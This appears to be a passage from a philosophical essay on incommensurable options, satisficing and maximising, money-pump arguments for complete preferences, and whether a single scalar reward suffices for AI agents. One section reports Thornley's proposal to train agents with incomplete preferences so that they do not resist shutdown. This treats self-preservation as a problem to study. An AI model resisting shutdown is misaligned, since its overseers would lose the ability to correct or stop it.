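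The economist Amartya Sen would call Raz's rule a form of maximisation. Sen used "maximisation" to mean choosing an option that is not worse than any other, and "optimisation" to mean choosing one that is at least as good as every other. In these terms, Raz rejected only the demand to optimise. An agent that follows his rule still compares its options and discards any it knows to be worse than another.

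The rule is harder to apply under uncertainty, as a problem from the philosopher Caspar Hare shows. Suppose two agencies will each use the same coin toss to decide someone's career. The first offers law with a pay rise on heads and music with a pay rise on tails. The second offers music on heads and law on tails, without a rise. The two outcomes are incommensurable whichever way the coin lands, so neither result makes the first agency's offer better. But the first agency gives her a pay rise in either career. Hare argued that she should take the first offer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If he is right, it isn't enough to compare the offers separately for heads and for tails. Repeated choices raise a further difficulty, the money pump, which belongs with the arguments about consistency.

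### Chang's case for comparison

Chang accepts that the small-improvement test rules out equality, but she denies that the options are therefore incomparable. She thinks they may stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity. Two options are on a par when they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

Chang's argument for parity compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Imagine a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is better than the last sculptor, so the two are comparable. She holds that a small difference in a single respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Applying this principle at each step back along the line implies that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. The argument resembles the paradox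 of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, though removing enough grains plainly does. Chang's principle may likewise seem safe for one step but fail over a long series.

Comparability matters to Chang because she thinks only a comparison can justify a choice. When options are equally good, people have sufficient reason to pick either. When options are incomparable, she argues, they don't have sufficient reason for either and can only "plump" for one, which is not acting for a reason. Yet a person who chooses law over writing novels because she needs financial security seems to act for a good reason. Many of life's most important decisions are hard in this way, and if they were all cases of plumping, reason would play little part in how people live.

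Raz avoids this result by counting incommensurable options as eligible. Chang suspects he was treating practical reason like the law, under which brushing your teeth is legal simply because no rule forbids it. Practical reason applies to everything people do intentionally, so she thinks nothing can be justified merely because practical reason doesn't rule it out.

Raz's side has a good answer to Chang's objection. The clarinettist's career is eligible because there are strong reasons for it which the reasons for law do not defeat, not just because nothing forbids it. The objection would be stronger against a view that made an option eligible with no reasons for it. Chang also complains that Raz seems to give equality and incommensurability the same practical significance. They do have the same effect on a single choice, since either option is acceptable. But if somebody then adds £1,000 to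 one option, the chooser must take the improved option only if the two were equal, not if they were incommensurable.

Parity also permits either option, so for a single choice Chang and Raz give much the same advice. But Chang, unlike Raz, believes that a person can create a new reason for one of two options on a par by committing herself to it. This would explain why people keep deliberating after concluding that neither option is better, and why doing so seems sensible. Elson doubts that such deliberation is good evidence for her view. He once found what looked like the best travel insurance policy and kept searching anyway, partly to reassure himself that he wasn't making a costly mistake. He also finds it hard to see how an act of will could create a reason without changing the facts in the way that making a promise does.

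### Incommensurability as vagueness

John Broome, a philosopher and economist, agrees that people often can't rank their options, but he thinks this is because "better than" is vague. The word "bald" is vague too, because some men are borderline cases and counting their hairs doesn't settle whether they are bald. Similarly, perhaps the two careers are a borderline case of one being better than the other.

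Broome compares this view with Raz's by lining up a series of options, such as legal careers that differ only in pay, from £20,000 to £500,000, and comparing each with the clarinettist's career. Suppose music is better than the worst-paid legal career but worse than the best-paid one. Between them is a zone in which neither law nor music seems better. Raz would say that throughout this zone it is false that either career is better, while Broome would say that it is neither true nor false. If £70,000 and £71,000 both fall inside the zone, the pay rise won't clearly make law the better choice on either view, so the small-improvement test cannot show which view is right.

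Broome has a separate argument about the edges of the zone. It is hard to believe that law becomes better than music at an exact salary, so the upper edge should be vague. Near that edge, it is false that music is better, but neither true nor false that law is. Broome then applies what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that one thing is better than a second, and not false that the second is better than the first, then the second is better. By this principle law is definitely better near the edge, so Raz's zone would need sharp edges, which Broome finds implausible. But several philosophers have published counterexamples to the principle, including Elson, who defends the vagueness view himself. Another argument for that view is its simplicity. Everybody already accepts that words like "better" have borderline cases, so there may be no need for incommensurability or parity as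 well.

Elson argues that if the vagueness view is right, something close to the rationalist conception survives. An agent may still be trying to do what is best, though sometimes it is indeterminate which option that is. It may then be indeterminate which option she is justified in choosing, whereas Raz and Chang would say that she is definitely permitted to choose either. The vagueness view is also the easiest for a maximiser to accommodate. It could treat the weights on its goods as imprecise and discard any option that comes out worse than another on every acceptable way of making them precise, so it would still reject the £70,000 salary in favour of the £71,000 one.

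Raz accepted that value terms can be vague, but thought incommensurability exists as well. His defenders can argue that stipulating a precise meaning resolves vagueness but not incommensurability. If we all agree to call a man bald when he has fewer than 10,000 hairs, the borderline cases disappear and nothing important is left to settle. If the person choosing a career decides that "better" will mean "better with pay counted double", she has a ranking, but she has learned nothing about whether to become a lawyer. Parfit likewise denied that vague concepts or ignorance explain why such comparisons are imprecise, and thought we would still find them imprecise if we knew all the facts. Broome can reply that borderline cases need not be trivial, and that how someone resolves one may matter a great deal. Chang doubts that vagueness explains why the choice is hard, since a person who knew the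 matter was merely indeterminate could resolve it arbitrarily and stop worrying.

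## The philosophical dispute over choosing what is good enough

Under Raz's rule, a lawyer acts against reason if she knowingly takes £70,000 when the same work would pay her £71,000. The American philosopher Michael Slote thought that a rational person may sometimes turn down what she knows would be better for her. He first defended this view in 1984, in a symposium with the philosopher Philip Pettit, then restated the cases and answered Pettit in his Tanner Lectures, *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* (1985).

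### Slote's moderate person

In one of the cases, a man selling his house receives a firm bid at a price he considers good enough. The buyer thinks the seller is out of town and doesn't expect an answer for several days, so the seller could wait for a higher bid without losing this one. He accepts at once anyway, because he has no interest in doing better. He isn't anxious about the sale, and he isn't trying to save effort, which was Simon's main reason for ending a search early.

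In another case, an office worker has a fridge of free snacks next to her desk. One mid-afternoon, she is neither hungry nor full. She would enjoy a chocolate bar, and she isn't dieting or worried about spoiling her dinner, but she doesn't take one because she is fine as she is. Slote admitted that the example may be too trivial to prove much, since someone who doesn't want a snack may not think of it as a good at all.

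He therefore turned to fairy tales, where the stakes are higher. A hero granted one wish asks for enough money to keep his family comfortable for life. He could have asked for far more, and admits he would be better off with more. Yet readers don't usually think him irrational, even though fairy tales are full of morals about human folly.

Pettit suggested that the hero might fear offending whoever grants the wish, or being corrupted by great wealth. If so, he is still seeking what is best for himself. Slote agreed that people sometimes have such motives but saw no reason to think they always do. He also rejected the argument that the hero must be maximising because he gets what he most prefers. By that reasoning, someone who gives up his life for others is seeking his own greatest good, because he prefers that they live. Slote was right that what people want can differ from what benefits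 them. A person can therefore knowingly refuse a benefit, but it doesn't follow that doing so is rational.

Slote defended turning down what one doesn't need, which is a narrower permission than a satisficer's freedom to take any option that is good enough. In a footnote, he considered a seller with firm bids of $80,000 and $90,000, and said that even a moderate person has no reason to refuse the higher one. Accepting it doesn't require grubbing for money, and nobody can be sure of never needing another $10,000. The hero of the fairy tale, by contrast, knows that he will always have enough.

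### Pettit's objection

Pettit replied that the hero has a reason to choose moderate wealth, since it is good enough, but no reason to choose it over great wealth. If he picks it over something he knows to be better for him, his choice is irrational.

Slote answered that rational people often choose without a reason to prefer what they choose. He had read that the politician Arthur Balfour once spent twenty minutes looking for a reason to take the left or the right staircase up to a party, when a sensible guest would just pick one. But unlike the staircases, the hero's options are not equally good. The hero sees that great wealth would make him better off, and Pettit wants to know what outweighs that advantage.

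Slote's better answer was that great wealth is much more than the hero needs, and that for a moderate person this is itself a reason to refuse it. To show that lack of need can be a reason, he imagined someone who can have either one or two free copies of the morning paper. Many people would take one, even if a second copy were no trouble to carry and nobody else would go without. Slote argued that if lack of need can decide between options that are equally good for a person, it would be odd if it could never outweigh a difference in how good they are. He also thought that being satisfied with one's present situation could be a reason to stay in it. A hotel guest reading a newspaper will probably decline to swap it for an identical copy, just because he is doing fine with the one he has.

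Slote needed a case in which lack of need clearly outweighs a real benefit, and the newspaper cases don't provide one. A second copy would do the reader no good, so she has no reason to take it, and we don't need a reason against taking it to explain her choice. The guest would gain nothing from the swap either. More money would do the fairy-tale hero some good, so his wish could be such a case. The snack is the only other candidate, and both cases are disputed.

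Another objection is that the hero is weak-willed in Donald Davidson's sense, because he does one thing while believing that it would be better to do another. Slote replied that the hero can believe great wealth would leave him better off without believing that asking for it would have been the better thing to do. Given his moderate tastes, he can think that he made the right wish. This reply makes Slote's position less radical, because his hero no longer acts against his own view of what he should do. The remaining dispute with Pettit is over whether moderation provides a reason that can compete with the hero's own good.

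Slote argued that maximising is an unattractive trait, not that it is irrational. In his view, people who always try to get the most out of a situation lack spontaneity and look needy and grasping to others. This may be true of someone who spends a week haggling over a sofa, but someone who accepts the better of two existing offers doesn't look grasping, as Slote allowed in the case of the two firm bids. His argument therefore supports a habit of not chasing the best option more than it supports refusing the best option when it takes no extra effort to get.

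### Satisficing in one part of life

Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, took a position between Slote and Pettit. A person's goals, such as a good career, a healthy family and a pleasant house, compete for her time. Schmidtz called the best result in one area of life a local optimum and the best result for her life as a whole a global optimum. Someone who tried to reach every local optimum would do badly overall. If she moved every month to a slightly better house, she would keep paying to move and never have time to enjoy where she lived.

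A person can limit the time she spends on a search, or she can stop once she finds an option that is good enough, which is satisficing. Schmidtz mentions Jay Rosenberg, who listed the features he wanted in a house and resolved to buy the first one that had at least 85 per cent of them. The first house he saw had exactly 85 per cent, so he bought it.

A maximiser who counts the cost of searching will stop early too. Suppose a house buyer has a one in ten chance of finding a house worth £5,000 more to her than the best so far. Another round of searching is worth £500 on average, so she should stop if it would cost her £800. Schmidtz thought satisficing was still a distinct strategy because people usually don't know these probabilities, and finding them out takes effort too. A shopper could spend as long calculating when to stop comparing toothpastes as she would have spent comparing them.

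But on his view satisficing is only ever a means to something else. Suppose a house seller receives offers of $200,000 and $210,000 at once, both satisfactory, and prefers the larger. She can't justify taking the smaller offer on the grounds that it is satisfactory, because the larger one is too. Slote would also tell her to take the larger offer, so the two philosophers disagree less about house sales than their general claims suggest.

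Schmidtz also separated satisficing from moderation, which concerns how much a person wants. Someone who is determined to be a millionaire by thirty, and will stop there, is a satisficer with immoderate aims. A maximiser, meanwhile, may need very little to be as satisfied as possible. If a person values a moderate life for its own sake, or because it leaves more time for thought, she has a reason to choose the more moderate of two satisfactory options. Slote's hero can therefore be rational, so long as he can say why he values moderation. Schmidtz criticised Slote for relying on our feeling that such choices make sense without explaining why they do.

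### Pleasure and achievement

Slote and Schmidtz discussed how people choose but said little about the goods they choose between. Hurka argues in *Satisficing and Substantive Values* that satisficing suits some kinds of good better than others. He also distinguishes absolute-level satisficing, where an outcome is good enough if it reaches a fixed threshold, from comparative satisficing, where it is good enough if it is reasonably close to the best the agent could bring about.

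Suppose a person's well-being runs from 0 to 100. The absolute threshold is 50, and the comparative standard is half of the largest improvement the agent could make. The two standards then require the following:

| Present level | Best the agent can achieve | Absolute-level standard | Comparative standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| 60 | 90 | no improvement | 75 |

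When the person starts at 10, the agent cannot reach the threshold, so the absolute standard requires as much as maximising would. The comparative standard lets the agent stop at 25. When the person starts at 60, the absolute standard requires nothing and the comparative standard is stricter.

Hurka rejects the comparative standard for subjective goods such as pleasure, because it would allow someone to stop only part of another person's pain when they could stop all of it without any sacrifice. He finds the absolute standard attractive for these goods. On that standard, we should help a miserable office worker, but if she is already content, nobody, including her, has a duty to get her a chocolate bar.

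On some theories, objective goods such as knowledge and achievement are valuable however much people enjoy or want them. Hurka thinks these goods give everyone a duty to develop their talents. Bach or Einstein could have reached any ordinary threshold of achievement with very little effort, and an absolute standard would then have required nothing more of them. Hurka finds this implausible, even setting aside what other people gained from their work. He suggests that the duty is, if anything, stronger for more talented people. He also sees a difference in ordinary speech, where people talk of hoping to be happy but of trying to develop their talents to the full.

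Hurka accepts that either rule can go with either kind of good, and claims only that intuition favours a different rule for each. He also says that all of Slote's motivating examples concern subjective goods. That isn't quite right, because Schmidtz quotes an example from Slote's 1989 book *Beyond Optimizing* in which a woman wants to be a really fine lawyer, like her mother, but not the best lawyer she could be. Being a fine lawyer is an achievement, and her ambition seems sensible.

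The Bach case also depends on a duty to develop one's talent, which Raz would deny. On his view, a gifted cellist is free to become a gardener and needn't develop her talent at all, let alone as far as possible. Someone who shares this view can still admire Bach for doing far more than anyone could have required of him.

Hurka agrees with Raz that happiness is satiable, but in a different sense. Raz compared a happy person to a perfectly round circle, which can't become any rounder. Hurka replies that a happy person could become happier if she felt a more intense satisfaction with her life as a whole. He thinks happiness is satiable only in that nobody has a duty to increase it past a certain point. This change brings Raz's principle closer to satisficing, because there is now a better outcome that people may decline to bring about.

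### Preventing a better outcome

Consequentialists judge actions by their outcomes. Maximising consequentialists hold that an action is wrong unless it has the best outcome available, so a comfortable person may have to give away most of her money. Slote proposed that an action is right if its consequences are good enough compared with those of the alternatives. He also thought that ordinary morality sometimes allows a person to do less good for others than she could, even when doing more would require no sacrifice from her.

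Satisficing consequentialism is intended to let people keep some of their money, but Bradley (2006) objects in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* that every version he formulates also permits people to prevent a better outcome by bringing about a worse one. For example, a boat is about to rescue ten people from a rooftop in a flood, and saving eight counts as good enough. A bystander sends the boat away with only eight aboard, for no reason, and the other two drown. Because eight people are safe, the theory permits him to cause the two deaths. A standard set at 80 per cent of the best available outcome gives the same result.

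Mulgan (2001), in *How Satisficers Get Away with Murder*, had already used a similar case, in which someone can save ten people either with a sandbag or by killing an innocent person. Mulgan argued that satisficing consequentialism must allow the killing if it is to avoid unreasonable demands. Using the sandbag would leave one more person alive, but a theory that lets people keep money that could save several lives already accepts larger shortfalls. Turri, in *You Can't Get Away With Murder That Easily*, denies that Mulgan proved his point, but concedes that satisficers must explain a key component of their theory in more detail.

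Some satisficers therefore made the permission depend on how much the agent would have to sacrifice for a better outcome. Bradley argues that these attempts fail too. A simple condition of this kind can permit needlessly worse outcomes. Suppose people may fall short of the best only if achieving it would require a serious sacrifice. A woman can save ten people by giving up her savings, nine by pressing a green button or eight by pressing a red one. Saving ten would require a serious sacrifice, so if saving eight is good enough, she may press the red button, even though the green one would save another person with no further sacrifice.

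Chappell (2011), in *Satisficing by Effort*, avoids this by limiting how much effort people are morally required to make, rather than how much good they must do. Within that limit, they must do as much good as they can. Pressing either button takes the same effort, so the woman must press the green one if she keeps her savings. The bystander must leave the boat alone, because interfering with it saves him no effort. Chappell (2017) distinguishes this theory from Slote's, which he describes as the radical view that someone can rationally pick a worse option for no reason. His own aim is only to avoid excessive moral requirements.

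Slater (2024) replies to Chappell in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!*. He grants that Chappell's version escapes some of the cases usually thought fatal to satisficing and has some plausibility, but argues that its verdicts should still worry us. A limit on effort does seem open to a new kind of counterexample. If a man has such a violent temper that holding back from an attack takes more willpower than the limit allows, the theory seems to excuse him. A defender could raise the limit whenever a life is at stake, but then people would again have to make enormous efforts for starving strangers. She could avoid that by treating killing as worse than letting die, a distinction that consequentialists usually reject.

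Even if Chappell can deal with such cases, his theory gives no reason to think that enough of a good is enough. Under it, people must maximise within a limit on effort, so the care-home assistant, which doesn't get tired, would have to plan the best day it could.

### Where Slote and Raz part

Raz could approve of the choices in many of Slote's cases without accepting Slote's account of them. If the hero's wish is enough to make his whole life happy, it fully satisfies the principle that people should be happy. The office worker has a reason to enjoy a snack and a reason to carry on with her afternoon, and perhaps neither reason is stronger. On Raz's account, neither person has turned down an option they had more reason to choose. Slote insisted that both had knowingly turned down something better for themselves.

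Slote and Raz differ most clearly when other people's interests are at stake. Slote allowed a person to do less good for others even when doing more would require no sacrifice from her. In Raz's example, a lifeguard who can save either three people or two must save the three.

Pettit's objection therefore doesn't apply to Raz's view. It concerns someone who picks one option while recognising another as better, which Raz also thought was irrational. If law and music are incommensurable, a musician doesn't need a reason to prefer music, because law isn't better. Pettit could object only by showing that one of the two careers is better. Schmidtz's argument about the two offers doesn't apply to Raz's view for the same reason. Schmidtz also held that a choice is rational only if the person didn't recognise clearly better reasons for an alternative, and Raz could accept that condition with little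 change.

Bradley's objection also fails against Raz, but only because Raz claims more than that moral principles are satiable. If morality consisted only of a satiable principle, someone who stopped contented people from enjoying a concert might do nothing wrong, since they would be happy enough without it. Raz could answer that respect for the music rules out spoiling the concert for no reason. The reasoning from the lifeguard case resolves the flood case, since the bystander moves further from saving everyone. Mulgan's case is not a problem for Raz either, because he never claimed that a good enough outcome could justify murder.

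Raz has more trouble than the satisficer with a case that Schmidtz borrows from the philosopher John Pollock. An immortal has a bottle of wine that improves so quickly that he would always do better to wait another day before drinking it. Elson's guarantee that there is always an undefeated option holds only when the options are finite in number, and here there are infinitely many days, each worse than the next. Raz's rule therefore excludes every day on which the immortal could drink. A satisficer can open the bottle as soon as the wine is good enough. Schmidtz's own solution is for the immortal to pick some date, perhaps New Year's Eve, because any date is better than never drinking the wine.

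## Whether consistency requires an agent to maximise a single number

Raz's rule lets an agent leave some options unranked, as long as it never chooses one it knows to be worse than another. Some philosophers and writers on AI safety object that a series of trades could leave such an agent with less than it had at the start. To avoid this, they argue, it must behave as if it were maximising the expected value of a single number. If they are right, an agent that cares about company and rest must decide how much rest a given amount of company is worth, whatever the nature of these goods.

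### The completeness axiom

The argument starts from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about an agent's preferences over prospects. A prospect is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 70 per cent chance of visitors and a 30 per cent chance of none. The theorem says that an agent behaves as if it maximised expected utility, meaning the expected value of some number attached to each outcome, if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, states them formally. In plain words they are:

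- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B in the agent's eyes, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: an agent that prefers a visit to a film also prefers a coin toss between the visit and a nap to a coin toss between the film and a nap.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse than B.

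Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives an example of someone who violates continuity. She prefers two candy bars to one, but won't accept any risk of sudden death, however small, for a chance of the second bar.

For an agent with several goods, completeness is the axiom that most needs scrutiny. The economist Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms, as quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026). It may look trivial because an agent with two options has to do something, and economists who infer preferences from choices reason this way. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the example of a consumer who takes 3 apples and 4 oranges when she could have afforded 5 apples and 2 oranges. The economist concludes that she prefers the first bundle.

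An agent may choose one bundle of goods over another without preferring it or being indifferent between the two. Thornley calls this a preferential gap and distinguishes it from indifference with the small-improvement test, which checks whether slightly improving one option settles the choice. An extra dollar, for example, may not settle a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. A preferential gap concerns an agent's preferences, whereas incommensurability in Raz's sense concerns the value of the options, so an agent could have a gap between two options whose values are comparable.

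Researchers often assume completeness because it makes their work easier. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises how developers collect data for aligning AI systems with human values. People generally have to say which of two alternatives they prefer and cannot report that the two are incomparable, which can make a rational person appear to make mistakes. However, Ribeiro and Cajueiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, show that without completeness it becomes computationally hard to test whether someone's choices fit any preference at all.

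### How two trades can leave an agent worse off

The theorem identifies which agents behave like maximisers of expected utility, but it doesn't show that other agents lose anything. Thornley complains that writers on AI safety have overlooked this for more than a decade. He reviewed the results they cite as "coherence theorems" and found none showing that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid choosing something worse than another available option. The closest is the complete class theorem, which concerns avoidable losses but assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

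The case for completeness therefore depends on money pumps. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off in some respect and better off in none, even though it knew in advance what it would be offered. Gustafsson discusses one that Chang suggested in 1997. An agent prefers A to A-minus, a slightly worse version of A, and has a preferential gap between B and each of them. It starts with A and may agree to swap it for B, since it doesn't prefer A to B. It may then agree to swap B for A-minus, since it doesn't prefer B to A-minus. If it makes both trades, it ends up with A-minus when it could have kept A.

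Let A be a legal career at £71,000 a year, A-minus the same career at £70,000, and B a career as a clarinettist. A person who swaps A for B and then B for A-minus ends up back in law, earning £1,000 a year less.

Sen's distinction between optimal options, which are at least as good as every alternative, and maximal ones, which are merely not worse than any, helps explain what went wrong. In a choice between A and B, both are maximal but neither is optimal, and the same holds for B and A-minus. An agent can therefore choose a maximal option at every step and still finish with A-minus, even though only A and B are maximal when all three are available. This cannot happen to an agent with complete and transitive preferences, because each swap it accepts is for something at least as good.

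None of this rules out choosing rationally with incomplete preferences. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) shows exactly when arguments like the small-improvement test reveal incompleteness, and concludes that such arguments need not reveal a problem for rational choice. The money pump raises a narrower problem about choices made in sequence.

### Refusing anything worse than an earlier option

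The agent doesn't have to make both swaps. Thornley proposes that it follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After swapping A for B, it has turned down A. It likes A-minus less than A, so it keeps B. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A-minus to B.

Thornley also proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which trades are coming and plans for them. Suppose turning down A leads to a choice between B and C. An agent that plans ahead will turn down A only if at least one of B and C isn't worse than A. If B is worse than A, the policy requires the agent to choose C. This would go against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and the agent would not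 have turned A down.

Gustafsson objects to letting past choices matter in this way. When the agent decides between B and A-minus, A is no longer available, so having once had it is a sunk cost. Only the agent's preferences among the remaining options should guide it, and these permit either choice. The mistake must therefore have been the first swap, which could lead to something worse than A and couldn't lead to anything better. He concludes that a rational agent refuses such swaps as a precaution.

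Precaution protects an agent from the simple pump, but Gustafsson has a longer one in which precaution leaves the agent worse off. Suppose the same person holds the offer of law at £71,000 and receives four further offers, one at a time. She stops as soon as she accepts one.

| Step | Offer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Law at £70,000 |
| 2 | Law at £69,000 |
| 3 | Music |
| 4 | Music at slightly lower pay |

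If she refuses all four, she keeps law at £71,000. She has a gap between either musical career and law at any of these salaries, so at step 4 she might accept or refuse. Refusing at step 3 could leave her with the worse-paid musical career and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to the better-paid one, so she would accept as a precaution. Step 2 is therefore a choice between law at £69,000 and the better-paid musical career, and again she might choose either. Refusing at step 1 could then leave her with law at £69,000 and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to law at £70,000. She therefore accepts £70,000 straight away, giving up £1,000 a year and getting nothing in return.

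Thornley's policy also protects her from this money pump. If she turns down music at step 3, she won't take worse-paid music at step 4, so she can safely refuse every offer and keep her £71,000. The dispute is therefore about whether she may let her earlier choices guide her.

Ignoring sunk costs is good advice for someone with a preference among her remaining options, because honouring them would mean giving up something she wants more. An agent with a preferential gap between its options gives up nothing by its own standards when it chooses on the basis of its history. Gustafsson can reply that it wouldn't be irrational for the agent to ignore its history either, so rationality alone doesn't protect it. But Thornley is predicting what advanced artificial agents will do, and it is enough for his prediction that they have good reason to follow the policy and lose nothing by it. People may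 do something similar. *Choices without preferences* (2025), in *Psychological Review*, uses a theory of rational choice with incomplete preferences to help explain why people honour sunk costs and stick with the status quo, which psychologists usually count as anomalies.

Thornley's policy doesn't create a lasting preference for B over A-minus. An agent that started with B and never had A could still swap B for A-minus, and would lose nothing by doing so. If the policy did work by changing the agent's preferences, it would face Gustafsson's objection that having to revise preferences to escape a money pump suggests the original ones were irrational.

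The arguments for the other axioms also depend on whether rationality requires complete preferences. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. He argues in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* that the pump for transitivity fails if rationality permits incomplete preferences.

### Whether the gaps would last

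An agent that follows Thornley's policy might avoid losses but gradually lose its preferential gaps. This would matter for Thornley's AI safety proposal in *The shutdown problem*, which is to train agents to have incomplete preferences so that they stay useful but don't resist being shut down.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes a rule for choosing between whole plans. At each point, the agent identifies which of the plans still open to it are acceptable by its preferences. Among these, it avoids any plan that was worse than another available earlier. Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule and knows the results of its choices will reach an outcome that is maximal among those available at the start. He extends the result to choices under uncertainty. His proofs require only that the agent's preferences never form a cycle that includes a strict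 preference, so they don't need transitivity.

He then considers the worry that each choice fills in a gap in the agent's preferences until it behaves exactly like an agent with complete preferences. He calls this trammelling. In a section written with Eric Chen, he imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will finish. But this doesn't show that the mule prefers hay, since it could just as reasonably have set off towards the water.

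One reader objected in a comment on Petersen's post that the rule merely moves all the trammelling to the first step. The objection has some merit, since a mule that picked a plan for its whole life on its first morning could later behave much like one with a complete ranking. Petersen has a separate answer for agents that don't know which choices lie ahead. Their preferences become more complete only if new options appear, and even then the number of mutually incomparable options limits how many gaps can close, and some gaps always remain.

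Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, raise a different worry, which they credit to Nate Soares. They model an agent with incomplete preferences as a group of subagents, each of which maximises its own utility. The subagents could make contracts that benefit them all, and these contracts would complete the group's preferences. The agent would then have a reason to remove the gaps in its preferences, even if no money pump forced it to. This argument assumes that every subagent cares only about its expected score, and that assumption matters for plan Z.

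### Whether advanced agents would avoid every money pump

Even a perfect set of money pumps would not show that advanced AI systems will satisfy the axioms, because such systems might tolerate being exploitable. Bales (2023) defends this possibility in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*. Unlike Thornley, he suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model how AI systems behave. He thinks the weak point is continuity, for which nobody has produced a real money pump. The closest case involves an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a risk of 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent or less. The agent gets a smaller and smaller reduction in risk for its penny, but it always gets some reduction, so it has no guaranteed loss.

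Bales also points out that many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If three directors rank three proposals in suitably different orders, each proposal loses to another by two votes to one. Boards like this survive in competitive markets. To exploit an agent through its preferences, somebody must know what they are and control the things it wants, and fraud or threats might work just as well. Making an agent fully consistent also takes computing power and development effort that could be used to improve it in other ways. Bales concludes that pressure to avoid exploitation may push AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, particularly in situations they often encounter, but he doesn't expect them to maximise it fully. According to Riley Harris's summary of the paper, Bales also rejects the claim that we could predict what an agent will do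 just from knowing that it maximises expected utility.

### No weighted sum selects plan Z

An agent that maximises a single number still needs a way to compute it. The obvious method is to add up weighted scores. Suppose the care-home assistant is choosing between three plans. Plan X has 10 points of company and no rest, plan Y has 10 points of rest and no company, and plan Z has 4 points of each. With this method, the assistant can never choose plan Z.

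Suppose company has a weight of w and rest has a weight of 1 − w, where w is between 0 and 1. This covers every pair of positive weights, because rescaling them to add up to 1 doesn't change the ranking. Plan X scores 10w and plan Y scores 10(1 − w). These scores add up to 10, so the larger is at least 5. Plan Z scores 4w + 4(1 − w), which is always 4, so X or Y always beats it. Negative weights could put Z first, but only by counting company and rest as bad for the resident.

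The assistant might not settle on one value of w. Economists often represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions, and *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* proves a result of this kind in a setting that draws on quantum theory. Suppose the assistant prefers one plan to another only when every weight from 0 to 1 favours it. Then it doesn't prefer X to Z, because Z does better when w is below 0.4, and it doesn't prefer Y to Z, because Z does better when w is above 0.6. Z is therefore maximal, meaning that the assistant prefers no other plan to it, even though no single weight makes Z the best plan. If the assistant considers only weights between 0.45 and 0.55, it prefers both X and Y to Z, but still prefers neither X nor Y to the other. So incomplete preferences can permit Z, but they don't always.

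Adding the square roots of the two scores instead puts Z first without any gaps. The total is 4 for Z and about 3.16 (√10 + √0) for both X and Y. The square root is concave, meaning each extra point adds less than the one before, so this formula favours plans with some of both goods. Taking the lower of the two scores also puts Z first. An assistant that uses either formula still maximises a single number, so the failure of weighted sums is not an argument against maximising.

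The order of the calculation matters once the assistant can choose at random. If it tosses a fair coin each morning between X and Y, the resident averages 5 points of company and 5 of rest, more of both than Z provides, so every weighted sum ranks the coin toss above Z. But she never has both goods on the same day. An assistant that averages each good first and then takes the lower average gives the coin toss 5 and prefers it to Z. One that takes the lower score for each day and then averages those scores gives it 0 and prefers Z.

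Wentworth and Lorell's subagents would agree to the coin toss, since one gets more company on average and the other more rest. The agreement would make sense if a quiet Tuesday made up for a crowded Monday. If the resident needs some company and some rest every day, the contract would make her worse off, and the mistake would be giving each subagent only one good to care about.

### Whether a single reward is enough

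In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising a scalar reward, which is a single number, is enough to produce intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, quote their claim that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. Silver and colleagues saw methods with several separate objectives as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues disputed this and argued that rewards should explicitly have several parts. A single number is a list with one entry, so scalar rewards are a special case of rewards with any number of parts, at least mathematically.

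Plan Z rules out weighted combinations of the two scores, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because a designer could make the reward equal to the lower score. The problem is harder when the agent receives rewards along the way. Designers normally use a Markov reward, which depends on the current situation and action but not on what happened earlier. Suppose that a day has two hours, each spent on company or rest, and that nothing in the second hour shows how the resident spent the first. If an hour of company earns c and an hour of rest earns r, then two hours of company earn 2c, two hours of rest earn 2r, and one hour of each earns c + r. That is halfway between the other two totals, so no choice of c and r makes the mixed day better than both. The designer could fix this by recording the first hour as part of the situation, but an assistant with many goods and long days would need to keep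 track of a great deal.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes a task in which an agent must maximise one reward while keeping the expected total of another within a limit. Every optimal policy for this task depends on the past, whereas a Markov reward always has some optimal policy that depends only on the current situation. No Markov reward therefore has the same optimal policies as the constrained task. The paper also reports a proof by Miura that Markov rewards with several dimensions can express strictly more tasks than scalar ones.

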